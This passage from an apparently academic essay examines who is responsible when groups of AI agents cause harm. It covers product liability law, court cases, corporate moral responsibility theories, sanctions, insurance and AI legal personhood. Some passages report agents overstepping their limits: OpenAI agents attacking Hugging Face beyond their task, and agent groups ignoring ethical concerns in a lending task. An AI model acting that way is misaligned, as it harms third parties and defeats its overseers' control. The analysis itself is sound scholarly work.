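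The patient would normally have to prove the defect and its link to his illness. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can recover the full amount from any one of them. The companies can then dispute their shares without delaying his payment, so he does not need a Shapley division or anything like it.

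The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a bad trade. Unless national law provides otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which is close to the situation Matthias described. The dosing sheet itself is probably not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient would therefore have to argue that the defect lies in the software that wrote the sheet. The clinic itself could count as a manufacturer if it developed the system for its own use.

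A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by making it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and has since done so. Negligence claims against a clinic or another deployer therefore depend on each country's own law. Medsker and Virmani add that a further EU proposal has pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act, which sets safety duties, back to 2027 and 2028.

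In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can access and do, to give named people meaningful responsibility for them, to test and monitor them, and to tell users what they need to know. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people may come to approve too readily. The framework is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation. Organisations remain accountable under existing law for what their agents do.

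Courts have so far dealt mostly with simpler programs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's false statement about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812. As Medsker and Virmani point out, the passenger had one clear loss, one company to sue and a simple chain of events. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a company can be held liable for what its program tells customers, even if the program itself cannot be blamed.

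Software suppliers may also be held liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to employers that used it. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that these employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it liable as their agent in the legal sense. The decision did not settle whether any discrimination had occurred.

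The case closest to a group of agents predates language-model agents. In 2017 a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin on the Singapore exchange Quoine at about 250 times the market price, after a fault had disabled the exchange's own pricing program. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. No human had known about the trades as they happened, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. In 2020 the majority considered what the programmer of the trading firm's software knew up to the time of the trades, and Quoine lost. The question was manageable because the programs followed fixed rules. The developer of a language model may know very little about the deals that agents running on it will make for other people.

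## Holding the collective itself responsible

If the people who build and own a group of agents know too little to deserve blame for what it does, one alternative is to blame the group, as people often blame companies. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) think there is little need to ask whether non-human agents can be legally responsible, because there is plenty of precedent. It is harder to say whether a company can be morally responsible, and whether the arguments for corporate moral responsibility also apply to a group of programs.

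### The argument from corporations

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards at every level. Yet, as List recounts, nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the disaster. Philip Pettit uses the case to argue that the company itself should have been answerable.

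Wanting to fill a gap in responsibility doesn't show that a company is responsible, just as a hurricane isn't to blame for destroying a town merely because no human is at fault. Defenders of corporate responsibility therefore have to show that a company is the right kind of thing to hold responsible. In 1984 Peter French pointed to the structure of large organisations, which have procedures for making decisions, enforceable codes of conduct, and roles that remain when the people in them leave. A decision made through this structure can belong to the company even if no employee would have made it alone.

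Pettit, later joined by List, applied the same conditions for responsibility to companies as to people. A company must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. List argues that a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Its board may consider a less risky course and reject it, and it may have an ethics committee whose verdicts change what it does. Outsiders can also challenge the company with moral reasons and get reasons back, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable".

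Critics can object that a company cannot act unless its members act, so the responsibility must always be theirs. List replies that a person cannot act without her cerebellum either, but nobody thinks the cerebellum performed the action. Members are responsible if they knowingly carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that made it. But their shares of the responsibility may not add up to what we would assign to one person who had done the same thing.

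### Applying the conditions to agents

The clinic's four agents face a significant choice when they decide whether to pass a dosing sheet or send it back, because a bad sheet can hurt someone. They have only partial control, since they decide what the draft contains but the pharmacist decides whether anyone uses it, and the clinic can rewrite their instructions at any time. That doesn't rule out responsibility, because employees can be responsible for what they do even though their employers control much of it.

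The condition about judgment is harder to meet. A language model can write a sensible paragraph on why it is wrong to endanger a patient, but in a group the judgment also has to affect the decision. In Shen and colleagues' consulting groups, some agents raised ethical concerns, but the others ignored them, and the groups had no procedure for taking those concerns into account. Piovarchy notes that some group agents seem to lack the capacity to respond to certain considerations, and so cannot act on them. The clinic's group is like this. Its checklist has no item on whether a sheet could mislead a tired nurse, so no draft can fail for that reason.

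The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to meeting the conditions in some ways. They could have stopped, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. But recognising this is different from judging the attack wrong. It is also unclear whether they formed a single group agent or were only many agents helping one another.

Many groups of agents dissolve within an hour. This need not excuse them, because the conditions for responsibility concern the moment of choice, and people also blame the dead. But a short-lived group is less likely to have been an agent, since it has little time to form goals of its own or hold itself to earlier judgments. After it dissolves, nobody is left to respond to blame. The clinic could restart the four programs with their old logs and ask why they passed the sheet, but they would be explaining the decision from records, much as a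 new manager might explain a predecessor's choices from the files.

Human companies dissolve too, sometimes to escape their debts. The law deals with this by continuing a company's legal existence for limited purposes. In Delaware, for example, people can generally still sue a company for three years after it dissolves. A similar rule could preserve an agent group's logs and money after its task ends. That would help a patient get compensation, but he would still have no one to blame.

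### List's parallel between companies and AI

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List describes a company as a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. He argues that if agency can exist in brains, computers and organisations, the conditions for responsibility should be the same for all of them. This claim does not depend on any current system meeting those conditions.

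List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes full responsibility for them. The system or its representative would need enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation. He makes a similar proposal for powerful companies. If Townsend Thoresen was not organised in a way that made it fit to bear responsibility, it should never have been allowed to run ferries.

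Engineers could try to build moral agency into a system by programming it with moral rules or training it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to verify, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Training may capture human judgment better, but it makes the system's behavior harder to predict. List also endorses an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct how the system reached a decision.

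Regulators have no agreed test for moral agency, so for now most cases would depend on the backup of a legal representative. List notes in a footnote Robert Sparrow's objection that an officer who must answer for an autonomous weapon will sometimes bear full responsibility for actions he could not control. This is a strong objection to blaming the representative but a much weaker one to making her pay, because she can charge for the risk or insure against it.

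Regulators would also have to license whole groups, because a group may do things its members would refuse to do alone, as in Shen and colleagues' lending task.

### Whether the analogy depends on human members

A company's ethics committee consists of people who already know what it is to wrong someone. The company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because these people can. List accepts that companies may get the ability this way, but argues that a machine could get it through another mechanism. He also concedes that people make up a company, whereas they usually only build an AI system and set it running.

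Stephanie Collins uses the comparison between companies and machines to reach the opposite conclusion. *I, Volkswagen* (2022) argues that we don't blame robots, so if companies were only complicated robots, as many defenders of corporate responsibility imply, we shouldn't blame them either. *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* adds that some existing machines seem to meet Pettit and List's conditions, because they can gather evidence and judge what should be done. Collins thinks these machines are still not blameworthy, so she concludes that the conditions leave something out.

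Collins argues that to be blameworthy, an agent must be capable of "moral self-awareness", a felt recognition that it has done wrong. Her reason is that blame aims partly to make a wrongdoer feel remorse, and forgiveness usually follows when it does. Punishment is also supposed to be something the offender suffers. These practices make no sense when applied to an agent that feels nothing.

In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Collins argues that a company can feel, through its members, that it did wrong. Suppose an executive, while doing her job and because of it, thinks about the company's conduct from the company's point of view and feels that "we did wrong". Collins holds that this feeling is also the company's, because members are literally parts of an organisation, as an engine is part of a motorcycle. A group whose members are all unconscious programs has no part that could feel anything,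 so on this view it cannot be blameworthy, however well it reasons about ethics.

Sepinwall thinks that even ordinary companies are not fitting targets of blame, because a fitting target must be able to feel guilt as well as be a moral agent. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* presents her argument that corporations have no feelings and so cannot feel guilt, which means it makes no sense to blame them. By the same reasoning, a group of unconscious agents would not be a fitting target either. Collins agrees about such a group but disagrees with Sepinwall about whether an executive's guilt can also be the company's.

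The philosopher Kendy Hess denies that feeling is necessary for moral agency. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) argues that companies, without being conscious, can meet three increasingly strict versions of Kant's requirements for a moral agent. A company can act on principles that everyone could adopt, give itself those principles, and use insights that come from empathy. If consciousness is unnecessary, a group of unconscious agents could in principle do the same. However, a company gets its insights from empathy through employees who empathise, while a group of programs would have to get them from what humans have written or from the people it deals with.

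Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes a more general case that does not rely on groups. Semler imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. It harms someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason to excuse it merely because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. People often understand wrongs they have never suffered. A man can understand the wrongs women face at work, for example. But that man has experiences of his own, and Semler admits that no known being understands morality without any consciousness.

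Sepinwall's requirement also implies that humans who cannot feel guilt should not be blamed. Some psychopaths may be unable to feel guilt, yet many people blame them for their crimes. If that blame is reasonable, being able to feel guilt cannot be necessary for blame. Defenders of the requirement can say that such people deserve restraint instead of blame, or that a human who feels pain and fear is still very different from a program that feels nothing.

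Even if an unconscious group could deserve blame, blaming it would do little for the person it harmed. Shoemaker (2019) describes a similar frustration with companies, which seem blameworthy even though people angry at them find no proper target for their anger. A patient's family that shouted at the clinic's four agents might feel worse after getting a fluent apology.

### Groups of humans and agents

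For some time, most organisations that use AI agents will also have human members. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox discusses such groups using the example of Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many people made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame may be small, and only the state as a whole seems fully culpable. Storrs-Fox asks whether that would still be true if AI agents had filled many of the roles.

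He argues that a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply its understanding of morality to that action. This requires humans to play a suitable part in bringing the action about, so having some human members is not enough. His condition is stricter than Collins's, which an executive could satisfy by feeling guilty on the company's behalf afterwards.

The pharmacist who signs forty sheets an hour is human, but she has no real chance to consider whether a particular sheet is safe. On Storrs-Fox's view, the clinic might then not be culpable for passing that sheet. It could still be culpable for arranging the work so badly, because its human managers chose that arrangement and could have considered the danger.

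Storrs-Fox argues that we can't always avoid the problem by blaming the humans in a mixed group as a smaller group, because they often won't form one. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, because only the company coordinates them, and replacing all the right-handed employees with programs would not change this.

Storrs-Fox's view has the uncomfortable implication that a company could make itself less culpable by removing humans from its decisions. He therefore suggests that, as far as possible, AI agents should act only as members of groups that include humans. The rule would need to specify what the humans must be able to see and stop, or companies could comply by collecting more hurried signatures.

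### What sanctions could do

Sanctions can be useful even if the group doesn't deserve them. A fine on a company takes money from its owners and sometimes leads it to cut jobs or raise prices, so it can harm people who did nothing wrong. Collins argues that an organisation should divide such costs among its members according to how far each was implicated in the wrong. The clinic's agents own nothing, and losing money would not matter to them if they had any. Whoever funds them would pay the fine, so it works only if that person can change how the agents behave.

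A group could hold a reserve to pay for harm it causes, but a small reserve weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose an owner sets up a group of agents as a separate business with a reserve of $50,000. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that the group will cause $2 million of harm, and a check costing $5,000 would prevent this. The expected harm is $20,000, so the check is worth paying for. But the business can lose only its reserve, so its expected loss is $500, and an owner who cares only about money will skip the check. The reserve would have to exceed $500,000 for the check to save the owner money.

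Compulsory insurance can solve this without tying up so much money. An insurer that had to cover the full $2 million would charge at least $20,000 a year without the check, and much less if it could verify that the check took place. However, insurers depend on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. If ten thousand clinics use AI agents that run on the same model, one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

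Redesign is often the most useful sanction. Courts sometimes order a convicted company to change its procedures under an outside monitor's supervision, but employees may resist or return to old habits. An operator can change an agent group's instructions, permissions and checks in an afternoon, though someone has to test whether the new version is safer. This resembles recalling a faulty car more than punishing an offender, and it requires no finding of blame.

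Shutting down a company can hurt thousands of innocent employees. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. A group of agents has no employees to lay off, so shutting it down usually does less harm, although its customers may depend on it. If the agents were conscious, their interests might count as well.

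### Copies, resets and shields

Shutting down a group accomplishes little if the owner can start an identical one the next day. It is also unclear whether the new group would be the one that did the harm. Collins describes an organisation as a structure of roles that people fill, and compares the structure to a recipe. On that view, two copies of the clinic's group running at the same time are like two dishes made from one recipe. If one dish poisons somebody, it makes sense to throw away the other in case the recipe is at fault. Shutting down the second copy of the group would make sense for the same reason, but that copy has done nothing that deserves punishment.

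Conversely, if the clinic resets the agents by erasing their memory but keeps the same model, instructions and checklist, they may repeat the mistake. Regulators would therefore do better to attach orders to the design and its owner than to a particular run of the agents. An order could forbid anyone to use the faulty checklist again, and a public register could list the owners who had received such orders.

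Owners may also use a collective to avoid liability. A company could move its riskiest work to a group of agents in a subsidiary with little money, then blame the agents when something went wrong. Courts can sometimes make owners pay if the owners have abused a company's separate legal status, but victims often find this hard to prove. A simpler rule would make the owner pay whatever the group's reserve and insurance did not cover. List makes the same point about blame, arguing that holding an AI system responsible should not excuse the people who authorised or designed it, just as holding a company responsible does not excuse the directors who authorised its conduct.

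### Legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have this status, but it doesn't imply that they matter morally in themselves. List distinguishes rights that protect an entity for its own sake from rights that society grants because they are useful. A university, for example, has the right to sign contracts because it could not educate anyone otherwise. List thinks AI systems could receive rights of the second kind if this served humans and other beings that matter in themselves, but he suspects that it would not while the systems have only limited autonomy. Hess (2013) similarly argues in *If You Tickle Us* that a company can be a moral agent without being a person entitled to the protections humans have.

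In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters said robots could then carry their own insurance. Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. The Parliament changed its position in 2020 and said AI systems should not have legal personality.

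The idea has returned with AI agents. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can grant separately. An agent might receive only those needed to make contracts and face sanctions, and no one would have to settle whether it is conscious. Similarly, maritime law lets a creditor who cannot reach a ship's owner sue the ship itself, which a court can seize and sell. Treating AI agents this way would be most useful when a group of them kept running after its owner had disappeared.

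*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues instead that the law should give AI agents duties without rights, and that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law. This avoids creating a new kind of property owner, but if an agent that owns nothing breaks the law, the victim still needs a human or a company to sue.

The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the possibility of legal personality for AI in a discussion paper in July 2025, without recommending it. Some American legislators want to rule it out. Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient, prevent them from owning property or serving as company directors, and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. The rule on harm does not depend on whether AI systems are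 sentient, which a statute cannot settle.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a different reason for caution. Humans make the decisions for a company, a river or a Hindu god that has legal personhood. AI agents could make such decisions themselves, so a company run by them might buy property and bring lawsuits with no human in charge. Corporate personhood is therefore a weaker precedent than it seems, because legislators created it for organisations they expected people to run.

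Copying makes the problem worse because, if each group of agents could register as a person, an owner could create thousands in a day, each with its own small reserve and limited liability. A law could require substantial capital for every registration and keep the owner liable for any shortfall. But personhood would then add little for the clinic's patient, who can already sue the clinic.
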